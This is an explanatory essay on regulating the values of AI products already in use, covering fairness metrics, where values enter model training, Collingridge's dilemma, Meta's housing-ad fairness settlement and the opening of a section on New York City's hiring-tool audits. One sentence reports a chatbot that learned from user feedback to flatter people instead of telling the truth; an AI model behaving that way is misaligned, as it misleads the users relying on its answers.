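# How Regulators Can Change the Values of AI Products Already in Wide Use

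## How an AI product comes to carry values, and what can be changed after release

Regulating the values of AI products means changing whom a product favours, what it refuses, how it flatters and which political views it treats as neutral. Governments, courts and public agencies have mostly begun this work after a chatbot already had millions of users or a hiring tool had sorted thousands of applicants. Whether they can still succeed depends a good deal on where the values come from. Some come from a paragraph of instructions that an employee can rewrite in a few hours, while others come from months of training on text that nobody has read in full. Responsibility is also often split between the developer, which builds the model, and the deployer, which uses it in a product or decision, though one company may do both.

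Value alignment is the fit between how an AI product behaves and the values it ought to serve. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* divides the problem into a technical part, how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to encode. A system can reliably act on its encoded values and still do harm. Wa Nkongolo (2026) points out in *Pluralism in AI Governance* that software may faithfully carry out its operator's intentions and still reinforce inequality. Calling a product "aligned" therefore means little without specifying whom it is aligned with.

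Bias is a systematic difference in how a product treats people, groups or viewpoints that deserve like treatment. It is hard to decide which ones deserve it. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) argues that every charge of bias assumes a standard, which someone has to supply. The law supplies one for hiring. A chatbot's views on immigration involve no decision to audit, and there is no agreed neutral answer to measure them against. The paper proposes dropping the idea of an unbiased position and asking instead what position a model's text comes from. Its argument about standards seems right, but its proposal is less useful to a regulator, who has to name a standard before enforcing anything.

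Fairness is the wider moral demand that people get the treatment they are due, and it underlies most charges of bias. A fairness metric is a numerical proxy for fairness, such as whether selection rates or error rates are equal between groups.

### Why a regulator must choose a fairness metric

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and 60 of the A applicants and 30 of the B applicants would do the job well. In both groups, the hiring tool passes 80% of the applicants who would do well and 20% of the others. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but it passes 56 people from group A and only 38 from group B. If the employer adjusts the tool to pass 47 from each group, which keeps the total at 94, the selection rates match but the error rates differ between the groups.

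| | Equal error rates: A | Equal error rates: B | Equal selection rates: A | Equal selection rates: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able applicants who pass | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 | 42 of 60 | 27 of 30 |
| Other applicants who pass | 8 of 40 | 14 of 70 | 5 of 40 | 20 of 70 |
| Selection rate | 56% | 38% | 47% | 47% |
| Able applicants who fail | 20% | 20% | 30% | 10% |

Better engineering would not remove the conflict. If *q* is the share of applicants in a group who are able, and the tool passes a share *t* of them and a share *f* of the others, then the group's selection rate is *tq* + *f*(1 − *q*), or *f* + (*t* − *f*)*q*. When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, their selection rates differ by (*t* − *f*) times the difference in *q*. In this example, that is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percentage points. The difference is zero only if both groups have the same share of able applicants, or if *t*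 equals *f*, in which case the tool does no better than random selection.

Equal error rates also leave another disparity. Of those who pass, 86% of group A can do the job, compared with 63% of group B, so a pass is weaker evidence of ability for a candidate from group B. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues) cites a 2017 proof by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and co-authors that certain definitions of fairness cannot all be met at once. The paper warns that rules that ignore such conflicts cause confusion.

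The choice between equal error rates and equal selection rates depends largely on where the figures of 60 and 30 come from. If "able" means that a past manager gave a good rating, and managers marked group B down out of prejudice, then equal error rates reproduce that prejudice, and a regulator who suspects this has reason to insist on equal selection rates. If the figures are sound, equal selection rates expose able applicants from group A to three times the risk of wrongful rejection. Statistics cannot settle which concern should take priority, and regulators have chosen differently. New York City's audits of hiring tools use an impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the highest group's (here 38 ÷ 56, or 0.68), while the settlement over Meta's housing advertisements uses a variance metric, which compares the people who saw an advertisement with those eligible to see it.

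### Where the values enter

When a user asks a chatbot whether the country should stop immigration and the answer leans in favour of immigration, no one person determined that answer. The same is true when a hiring tool gives a warehouse applicant a score of 62 and the applicant gets no interview because the employer requires at least 65.

A chatbot starts as a base model, which its developer trains to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words. Leanings from this stage can last through later training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, the programs that grade a chatbot's answers during later training. One developer had trained two of them on the same human preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When grading one-word answers to the question of what is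 the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest. The researchers traced the difference to the base models and found the same split in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they compared.

Only the developer can redo this stage, and it is the slowest and most expensive to redo. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives rare figures on training time and cost for an open model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors and cost roughly $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went to the base model and nine to everything after it. Commercial developers at the frontier spend far more. The hiring tool learned from records of past applicants and what happened to them. Its vendor can retrain such a small model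 quickly, but finding records that don't reflect the old managers' habits may take much longer than the computing.

The goal that a system optimises also shapes its values. A base model is trained only to predict text, which favours whatever was common in its training data. A hiring tool's goal might be "stayed at least a year", which indirectly lowers the scores of people with long commutes or sick relatives. Wa Nkongolo calls clicks, purchases and viewing time "thin" stand-ins for what people value, since they record impulse better than reflection. A developer can rewrite a goal in an afternoon but then has to retrain the model. Lost revenue is often the larger cost, because the old goal made money.

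The base model then goes through post-training, which commonly has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from judgements, by people or other models, of which answers are better. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested small models at successive points in post-training with 550 value-laden questions, some of them on immigration. Most of the change in the models' answers came during supervised fine-tuning. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of everyday tasks meant to teach models to follow instructions, had the side effect of raising the share of answers favouring immigration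 by 15 points, with almost no increase in neutral answers.

Preference training on a standard dataset then moved the stances on immigration by at most 18 points. The preferred and rejected answers in such data mostly expressed the same values, so there was little to learn from them. When Bhatia and colleagues built data in which the paired answers clearly differed in values, the stances did move. A regulator who asks for "more preference training" may therefore see little change unless the preferred and rejected answers differ on the value in dispute.

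An order to retrain on balanced data has a similar weakness. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers, varying the share that matched one group's majority opinion from 0 to 100%. On the questions covered by the training, the models exaggerated any imbalance in the data. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mix brought eleven Llama models, most of them skewed, back to the middle. Direct preference optimisation, a popular form of preference training, left them close to where they started when it used an even mix. Some sequences of methods could not restore balance with any mix. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the numbers may not carry over to a large commercial chatbot. But requiring "balanced data" does not determine what values the model will end up with. The developer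 can change post-training, as can the deployer where the developer allows further tuning. This takes days or weeks, plus the time to test what else has shifted.

The system prompt is far quicker to change. It consists of standing instructions that the operator gives a chatbot before the user's message. Adding a sentence there about presenting both sides of the immigration debate can alter the chatbot's answer within minutes, at almost no cost. Several parties may write the prompt. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Kirsten et al., 2025) describes a stack in which the model's provider, the deployer and outside developers each add instructions without seeing what the others wrote, while the user sees none of them. The study compared six commercial models across 50 demographic groups and found that the same information about a person had different effects in the system prompt and in the user's message.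 Even a cheap edit may have side effects that nobody has measured.

The employer's settings are the hiring tool's closest equivalent to a system prompt. If the employer lowers the cut-off from 65 to 60, the warehouse applicant, who scored 62, gets an interview, but neither the score nor the way the tool calculates it changes.

Filters are separate programs that block or replace a request or an answer. The developer or deployer can add one in hours or days, but it will usually block some harmless answers too. In hiring, a filter may reject everyone with a gap in employment before the tool computes any score. The interface, which the deployer controls, also matters. Suggested questions influence what people ask, and a ranked list of candidates can lead a recruiter to stop reading after the first ten. Redesigning a screen takes days or weeks of ordinary software work.

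User feedback, such as thumbs-up marks from chatbot users or clicks from recruiters, can become training data for the next version of a model. This is one way a model comes to please people instead of telling them the truth, as in OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update of 2025. A developer can stop collecting this feedback at once, but removing what a model has already learned from it requires returning to an earlier version or training the model further.

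### Intended, embedded and realised values

With so many layers, a product can easily end up with values its makers did not intend. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguishes between intended, embedded and realised values. Intended values are the ones the designers aim for. A value is embedded (he says "embodied") only if the designers built the system for it and proper use of the system promotes it because of that design. Realised values are the ones that come about in practice. A badly designed pacemaker is intended to promote well-being but fails to embed that value. A single crash of a self-driving car realises harm but does not prove that the design lacks safety.

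A careers chatbot in Europe shows why the distinction matters. A public employment service launched it for jobseekers in early 2024. It ran on ChatGPT, so OpenAI was the developer and the service was the deployer. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (Motnikar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of 16,908 sessions from two months of use. It selected 187 ethically sensitive conversations, analysed 593 outputs from them, and identified 32 kinds of value misalignment. Because the study chose sensitive conversations, these figures don't show how often the chatbot went wrong. The chatbot offered people a range of careers, as a rule against discrimination would require, but its recommendations still reinforced gender stereotypes. It fell short of the intended value of equal treatment in ways that showed only in real conversations.

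Van de Poel's scheme suggests matching the intervention to the cause of the harm. If the design is sound but people use it badly, the use should change, through instructions or the interface. If proper use causes the harm, the design should change. If nobody had thought of the harm, the designers should add a value to those they aim for. The scheme seems too lenient in one respect. On this account, a recommender system that feeds people falsehoods does not embed untruth, because no designer wanted it to. Van de Poel answers that once a harm recurs systematically, the designers acquire a duty to redesign. Leaving intention out altogether would absurdly imply that a bread knife embeds killing. His answer is workable for a regulator, who would have to prove a pattern of harm instead of a motive, but that pattern appears only after release.

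### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge of Aston University gave the standard account of an old problem in governing technology, that evidence arrives late, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society could still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes the book on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then the technology is entrenched because other technologies, habits and interests have grown up around it. Collingridge called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its control cost. In his studies, this cost was high for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power.

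He did not think the problem was hopeless, a point that *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) repeats when it applies the dilemma to AI. He advised keeping options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to undo. The record since 1980 partly supports him. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recalls that industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before starting to clean them up, and that control did catch up. Control was easiest where the harm arose in a familiar way, as with exhaust fumes. Risks have proved harder to control when they depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, or when they come from diffuse, loosely defined capabilities. A persuasive chatbot with hundreds of uses seems to pose both kinds of risk.

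Software that a company updates centrally may weaken the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. A carmaker has to recall cars one by one to fix a faulty brake, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change the system prompt once and every user gets the new behaviour. Changing the base model still takes the long lead time and heavy capital that worried Collingridge, but changing several of the layers above it takes neither. For hosted products, a patch that arrives too late for the first users can still protect the rest, so *The Moral Check* (2026) goes too far when it dismisses "emergency prompt-patches", along with corporate apologies and lawsuits, as reactions that come too late. A better objection is that the company can withdraw the patch as easily as it made it, and people outside may not notice.

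AI products also become entrenched because users come to depend on them as they are. Some users have arranged their work around how a product behaves, others have grown attached to its manner, and both groups will protest when it changes. If a regulator switches off a service, its users also lose whatever benefits it gave them.

Correcting a model can also change the products built on it. The employment service could edit its own instructions and screens, but OpenAI owned the underlying model, and a correction to it could alter the careers advice without any decision by the service. Values also pass between models. Liu and colleagues gave skewed "teacher" models test questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, none of which asked for opinions, and trained smaller "student" models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the students took on some of the teacher's lean.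 Correcting the teacher afterwards does not change students that have already been trained.

The dilemma returns most fully with downloadable models. Once people hold copies on their own machines, no central update reaches them, and *The Moral Check* is right that taking down the original cannot recover derivatives that nobody tracks. A correction may also be undone. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when someone scales back the changes from the last stage of training, which anyone who has the model from before and after that stage can do. In models trained in two stages, between 48 and 59% of the tested answers flipped back when the second stage had reversed the lean of the first, compared with about 1% or fewer when both stages leaned the same way.

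### The levers

A remedy is what a regulator or court requires a company to do about a problem. Guha and colleagues propose asking whether complying with a remedy is possible, and whether it would reduce the harm at a reasonable cost. The main remedies for products already in use are described below.

- Information demands oblige a company to hand over documents, test results, prompts or logs. They change no behaviour directly, and the agency needs staff who can check what arrives.
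- Audits test the product. A black-box audit uses only the inputs and outputs available from outside, while a white-box audit also opens up the model's internals and sometimes its training data and records. Guha and colleagues, writing about the United States, found no agency well placed to run them and doubted how far one could trust private auditors' independence.
- Negotiated settlements trade an end to legal proceedings for specific changes, which can reach as deep as the goal a system optimises.
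- Purchasing conditions limit what public bodies may buy, and so bind only companies that want the business.
- Suspension takes a product or feature out of use until the company fixes it. It acts fast, and dependent users bear part of the cost.
- Deletion orders require a company to destroy data, or a model trained on them. They reach the deepest layer, though not the copies in other hands.
- Fines put a price on the violation and usually leave the choice of repair to the company.

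## Meta's housing advertisements and a fairness target supervised by a court

On June 21, 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over who got to see housing ads. Six days later a federal court in New York approved a settlement that required Meta to pay a fine, stop using one advertising tool, report regularly and submit to an outside reviewer. Meta also had to write new software to hold the audiences of housing ads to a numerical fairness target, under the court's supervision until June 2026.

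### How delivery can skew when the targeting is neutral

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, say adults within 15 miles of Charlotte, and a budget. This choice settles only who may see the ad. Meta's software picks the people who do see it, by holding an auction among competing ads each time it has a space to fill on someone's screen. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the competitors:

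total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking on the ad. Advertisers usually set only the budget, and Meta's software chooses their bid for each user.

Suppose an ad for a flat has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05, and the strongest rival ad is worth 0.30. Meta's model uses past clicks to predict a 3% chance that a certain woman will click and a 2% chance that a certain man will, though both want to move and could afford the rent. The ad is worth 0.35 when the woman is looking (10 × 0.03 + 0.05) and 0.25 when the man is (10 × 0.02 + 0.05), so she sees it and he sees the rival ad. Over thousands of auctions, a small gap in predicted clicks can produce a large gap in who sees the ad, even though the landlord asked to reach both sexes and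 no engineer decided to leave men out.

The predictions may be accurate, but someone still has to decide whether to equalise the outcome, as with the hiring tool. In housing, Congress has already restricted the role of group membership through the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin.

Researchers established the skew from outside the company with paired advertisements, a form of black-box audit. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and co-authors developed the method in 2019 and found skews by sex and by race. The auditor usually runs two ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and compares who sees each. Because the advertiser's choices are identical and rival advertisers affect both ads alike, a difference in the audiences points to the platform's own algorithms.

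An earlier remedy did not address this part of the system. In 2019 Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, and restricted the targeting options available to housing advertisers. As Imana and colleagues recount, a later audit led by Sapiezynski still found demographic bias in the tools that built audiences resembling an advertiser's existing customers. Restricting targeting changes who is eligible to see an ad, but does not change how the auction chooses among those people.

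### What the Justice Department alleged

The 2022 complaint followed an investigation by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, which issued a charge of discrimination and referred the matter to the Justice Department. According to the Justice Department's case page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint covered all seven characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. It challenged targeting by protected traits, the lookalike tool (by then renamed Special Ad Audience) and the personalisation algorithms that choose which eligible users see an ad.

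The most far-reaching charge concerned personalisation. The Justice Department alleged that Meta's delivery system used information about users, including their sex and race, to predict which ads were most relevant to them. As a result, the department said, the people who saw a housing ad differed from those the advertiser had targeted. Meta denied any liability or wrongdoing, and because the parties settled, no court ruled on whether skewed delivery breaks the law when the advertiser's targeting is neutral.

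Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time and a negligible sum for a company of its size. It withdrew the Special Ad Audience tool for housing ads and agreed to give the Justice Department 30 days to object to any new targeting option for them. Its main commitment was to build the Variance Reduction System, which it launched in January 2023, a little over six months after the settlement. The news organisation ProPublica had reported in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race, so most of the delay came before anyone had ordered a change.

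### How the Variance Reduction System works

The system compares an ad's eligible audience with its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone in that group who has seen this particular ad. If the two audiences differ in their mix of sexes or races, the system changes the ad's bids to bring the actual audience closer to the eligible one.

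Meta samples eligible users, with a target size of 6,000, and gives more weight to those who saw more ads in the previous 30 days. Accounts differ on which ads count. Imana and colleagues write that the weights use impressions (single showings of an ad) from all advertisers, while *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed Meta's compliance, cites the settlement as the basis for using only housing ads. If the weights come from housing ads, and Meta's software used to show more of those to women, then women count more in the baseline, and Meta measures new delivery against a standard that includes part of the old skew. Weighting by all ads reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the ads people saw last month still affect this month's target.

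Next, Meta takes each user's sex from their profile. It does not ask for race, so it estimates it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. This method combines US census statistics on the racial make-up of people with the user's surname and of people in the user's postcode to give a probability for each of four categories (White, African American, Hispanic, other). If one category has a probability above 50%, Meta counts the user in it. Meta then adds random noise to the totals, a technique known as differential privacy, so that nobody can use them to work out an individual's estimated race.

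From these counts Meta computes two shares for each group *g*. The eligible ratio, *E*, is the group's share of the weighted eligible audience. The delivery ratio, *D*, is the group's share of the impressions that the ad has had so far. The variance is half the sum of the gaps between them:

variance = ½ × Σ |*E*(*g*) − *D*(*g*)|

The variance is the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for delivery to match eligibility. It is unrelated to variance in ordinary statistics. Suppose men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women receive 60%. Each group's share of impressions is 10 percentage points away from its share of the audience, so the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%), or 10%. Meta computes one variance for sex and another for race.

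An ad with a variance of exactly 10% meets the looser of the settlement's two thresholds. In this example, women get 50% more impressions than men. The impact ratio, which New York City requires for hiring tools, would be 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67.

The formula is even more lenient towards skews against small groups. Suppose Black users make up 10% of an eligible audience, close to their share in the invented population that Guidehouse used for its tests. If an ad reaches no Black users and their impressions go to everyone else, the variance is again 10%, and the ad passes. The ad would fail the stricter 5% threshold, but Meta is allowed to let a large minority of ads miss that one. Coverage figures alone cannot distinguish an ad that shuts out a small group from one with a moderate skew between two large groups.

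In the last step, the system changes the auction by measuring an ad's variance as it runs and applying a multiplier to the advertiser's bid. In the example of the flat, a multiplier of 1.3 raises the bid for the man from 10 to 13. The ad is then worth 13 × 0.02 + 0.05, or 0.31, which beats the rival's 0.30, so he sees it. In the real system, a machine-learning module uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance measurement to predict whether raising or lowering the bid is more likely to reduce the variance. It does not look up whether the user is a man. The advertiser does not learn the multiplier or its effect on costs.

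Meta thus left the click predictions as they were and added a correction on top of them. This made a fix possible within months, without retraining the main models. It also means that ordinary delivery would resume if Meta turned the correction off.

### The targets and what Guidehouse verified

The agreement sets coverage targets, which are the percentages of housing ads whose variance must be at or below 10% and at or below 5%. It sets no limit for any single ad. Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the targets in January 2023, and the court adopted them as an order. They rose in three stages that year. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the target for racial variance of at most 10% went from 72.2% in April to 76.1% in August and 81.0% in December, where it was to stay until the settlement expired.

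Meta had to report every four months to Guidehouse, the reviewer it had proposed with the Justice Department's consent. The table gives the final targets and the coverage that Guidehouse verified for September to December 2023 and May to August 2024. The figures for the second period come from the October edition of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Housing ads | Variance | Target | Sept–Dec 2023 | May–Aug 2024 |
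|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 impressions or more | Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| | Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| | Race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| | Race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, at most 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| | Sex, at most 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| | Race, at most 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
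| | Race, at most 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, though it met some of the racial ones only narrowly in 2023. Results on race kept improving after the targets stopped rising, but about one in seven of the larger ads still had a racial variance above 10% in mid-2024. The figures can't be used to measure how much the system had improved delivery, because the first reporting period began on January 10, 2023, the day after Meta announced the launch.

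In each period Guidehouse's own calculation matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point. The match confirms only Meta's arithmetic, because Guidehouse applied the agreed formula to impression counts that Meta had supplied for each ad, already sorted by sex and estimated race. Guidehouse had no data on individual users or impressions from the real system, so it could not check whether the counts were right. Imana and colleagues point out that it also ran no test ads and received no information on costs.

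Guidehouse tried to test the steps that produce the counts. It invented a million users, with surnames, postcodes and sexes, and a thousand housing ads, and had Meta process them. While looking into the results, Meta discovered that its sampling software had been returning fewer users than requested without raising an alert. In the five weeks for which it had data, only 73.2% of samples were complete. As a worst case, Guidehouse counted every ad with a very small sample as a failure, and estimated that the fault had inflated coverage by at most 0.13 percentage points. Meta had beaten every target by at least 1.2 points, so the verdict did not change.

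The invented data also showed how much the privacy noise can affect the results. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) reports that 54.2% of the invented ads had a racial variance of at most 5% when Guidehouse calculated it without noise, compared with an average of 32.9% when Meta calculated it with noise. For one ad, 30 runs on the same underlying data gave variances from 2.9% to 26.3%. On average the noise made Meta look worse, so it is unlikely to have made Meta appear compliant when it was not. By October 2024 Guidehouse had identified two conditions in which noise could instead raise coverage, which were when many ads sit just above a threshold and when many have very few impressions. It concluded that the first did not apply to that period's data, and that the second resulted from a reasonable way of adding the noise.

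The noise also makes it harder for outsiders to challenge Meta's figures, because Meta can attribute a conflicting result from an independent test to noise. Imana and colleagues complain that Meta did not disclose the strength of the noise in its public documents or to the reviewer. Guidehouse's October 2024 report contradicts the claim about the reviewer, stating that the noise settings were in the January 2023 agreement on metrics, which Guidehouse was working from.

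Meta also paid its reviewer, Guidehouse, an arrangement that recurs in New York City's audits of hiring tools. In Meta's case, the Justice Department could reject the choice of reviewer, and it announced that Meta had to hand over any information needed for verification, with the court deciding disputes. Under these terms, Guidehouse could have sought deeper access than it used. It competently verified the agreed metrics, but its job did not include judging whether they captured fair access to housing ads.

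### The outside audit

In 2025, Basileal Imana, Zeyu Shen and two co-authors, at Princeton and the University of Southern California, published the first independent test of the system on live ads. They had only the data that Meta gives any advertiser. They needed to run the same ad with and without the system, which Meta applies whenever an advertiser declares that an ad concerns housing. Running an undeclared housing ad breaks Meta's rules, so they took ads for other things and falsely declared one copy of each to be a housing ad. Meta did not seem to object, and the false declaration could only subject the ad to stricter fairness controls.

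The tests used six ads: for a hair product associated with Black women, for golf, for two universities, for insurance and for a financial product. Testing each ad for sex and for race on three audiences gave 36 pairs. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, and the ads averaged about 1,500 impressions.

Measuring the racial makeup of an ad's audience required a workaround, because Meta tells advertisers the sex, age and region of the people who saw an ad but not their race. The researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, to build target lists in which all the Black voters lived in one set of media regions and all the White voters in another, so they could infer a viewer's race from the region of the impression. Each list had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women.

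The system reduced racial variance from above 10% in all 18 pairs to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs, so there was little to correct. Because the remedy's official reviewer could only recalculate the company's numbers, these results are the best available evidence that the remedy had a real effect.

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in their evidence. They did not know the eligible ratio Meta was using, so they estimated it by averaging the delivery of all the ads that ran with the system on. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because those ads will naturally lie near their own average. A separate check reduces this concern. Meta could match only some of the voters on the lists to Facebook accounts, and it matched White voters more often than Black voters. The matched lists were about 43% Black and 57% White,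 almost the same as the 42% and 58% the researchers had estimated from delivery.

On average across the 36 pairs, the system also reduced the number of people reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12.02%. The two figures largely reflect one effect, since spending $20 to reach 9.82% fewer people raises the cost per person by about 11%. The bid adjustments push an ad towards users it would otherwise have lost to a rival, and those users cost more to win. Meta passed this expense on to advertisers without showing it on their bills. A landlord might well accept spending a tenth more to correct a skew of this size, but a landlord with a fixed budget reaches fewer prospective tenants.

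The audit covered small-budget ads in one state, with balanced audiences and only two racial groups, and none of the ads was really for housing. The researchers had to show the two copies of each ad to different people to keep them from bidding against each other, so competition from other advertisers may have differed between the copies. Repeating each test on three audiences partly addresses this problem. The racial result was consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the exact percentages for reach and cost might well change with larger budgets or in other places.

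### Job and credit ads

The settlement covered only housing, but Meta chose to extend the system. Its vice-president of civil rights announced in October 2023 that the system now also covered job and credit ads in the United States (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*).

Imana and colleagues checked this by declaring the hair-product ad as housing, employment and credit in turn. When declared as housing, 43 to 44% of its impressions went to Black users, close to the estimated baseline of 42%. When declared as employment or credit, the share was 55 to 60%, not far below the 60 to 65% with no declaration. Variance stayed above 10% for employment and credit, the two voluntary categories.

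A test of one ad on three audiences is thin evidence, and real job ads may behave differently. Meta also did not break any numerical commitment, because the court-ordered targets did not apply to these categories and the researchers knew of no published targets that did. But Meta had the same software available for all three kinds of ad, and the correction was much stronger in the one category where a court could enforce a numerical target. The researchers see this as further evidence that self-regulation is rarely enough. A cautious reading is that the public can learn little from a voluntary extension until the company publishes its thresholds.

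### Gaps in the settlement

Meta could comply fully with the agreement and still do little for people looking for a home. Imana and colleagues attribute this to the agreement's counting method.

The variance measure counts impressions instead of people. If a housing ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women each receive half the impressions. If the baseline is also an equal split, the variance is zero, even though the ad reached only one woman. Meta already reports to advertisers how many separate accounts an ad has reached, so the researchers recommend measuring variance by accounts reached.

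The target also counts every ad equally, whatever its size. With a target of 81%, Meta may let 19% of ads miss the threshold, and those could be the largest ones. The researchers estimated the possible effect using nearly 33,000 US political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and audience figures and which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. Leaving out a random 19% of these ads would exempt 19% of the impressions, but leaving out the largest 19% would exempt 78.9%. With the weaker target of 61% for the 5% threshold, the exempt share could reach 90.3%.

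This calculation shows what the wording allows, but the researchers offer no evidence that Meta took advantage of it. Guidehouse's results weakly suggest that it did not, since ads with more than 1,000 impressions had better coverage than the wider group in every row of the table. But that category includes both ads with 1,100 impressions and ads with a million. Setting separate targets for small, medium and very large ads would close the loophole, and so would having the reviewer check which ads tend to fail. Either would take little extra work, since Meta already sends the reviewer each ad's impression count.

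The last gap concerns levelling down, which means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. In the flat example, the system could have removed the difference between the man and the woman by leaving his bid unchanged and cutting hers from 10 to 8. The ad would then have been worth 0.29 to her, less than the rival's 0.30, and neither person would have seen it. The targets allow this because the variance formula uses shares, not totals.

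The audit found signs of this in practice. In four of six paired tests with the hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less with the system on than with it off. In a fifth, one group lost much more exposure than the other gained. Showing an ad to fewer of the Black women it is aimed at hardly advances civil rights, and the mechanism would be the same for a housing ad. The researchers suggest a simple requirement that total impressions not fall when the system is on.

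Ebadolahi (2025) adds in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that the system corrects only for race and sex, although the complaint also named religion, disability, familial status and national origin. No change to the formula would fix this omission. The system also treats race and sex separately, so an ad could reach the right share of women and the right share of Black users, with both variances at zero, while reaching very few Black women. Ebadolahi, writing for the civil-rights organisation Upturn, argues that a fair system would also cover ads for education, insurance and health care.

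### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues then tested whether fairer delivery had to mean reaching fewer people. They divided the $20 into four budgets of $5 and ran separate campaigns aimed at Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the vast majority of another 36 comparisons with ads under Meta's system, the split budgets reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. The method is also easy for advertisers to understand, unlike the bid multiplier.

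This is convincing proof that Meta's system was not the best available, but it has problems as a replacement. Equal budgets suit the audience the researchers built, which was divided into equal quarters, and even then they do not guarantee equal impressions. In an ordinary city the groups differ in size, so somebody would have to choose the shares, which again raises the question of the right baseline. Housing advertisers could not do the splitting themselves, because the settlement bars targeting options tied to race or sex. Meta would have to do it for them, using its estimates of race. That might be defensible as a remedy, but Meta would be running separate campaigns by race to fix a complaint that began partly with targeting by race, and a court might want to hear arguments about that. The researchers present the method as a prompt to look for better designs, not as a finished solution.

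Neither their paper nor Upturn's summary of it includes a reply from Meta. The company's public position is still Austin's 2023 account, which describes the system as an advance in fairness and cites the reviewer's findings of compliance.

### After the court's supervision

The court's oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether the system still runs, or in what form.

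Public reporting had tapered off well before that date. The last report listed on the Justice Department's case page covers May to August 2024. Guidehouse published it that October and updated it in December. The settlement required a compliance report every four months until it expired, so reviews of three further periods should have followed by the end of 2025, but that December the page still listed only five reports. The Justice Department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025), a page that New York prosecutors set up for news of the case, last changed on January 24, 2025. Meta promised in December 2023 to post the reviewer's reports on its own page "on an ongoing basis", but in July 2026 that page carried no update later than the promise itself. The missing reports may exist unpublished, and their absence doesn't prove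 that Meta has switched anything off. But the public has no coverage figures for the last 22 months of supervision, from September 2024.

If Meta still lets advertisers declare an ad as housing, outsiders can test whether the declaration still changes who sees the ad, without waiting for an announcement. They can rerun the pairs from the audit by Imana and colleagues, which needed an advertiser's account, a public voter file and, for its 36 pairs, at most $1,440 of advertising.

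## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's law on hiring tools requires employers to pay for a bias audit and publish the result, good or bad. Unlike Meta's settlement, it sets no numerical target. The City Council passed the law, Local Law 144, in late 2021, and it took effect on July 5, 2023, after two delays. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its supporters expected publicity to push employers and vendors towards fairer tools.

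### What employers have to do

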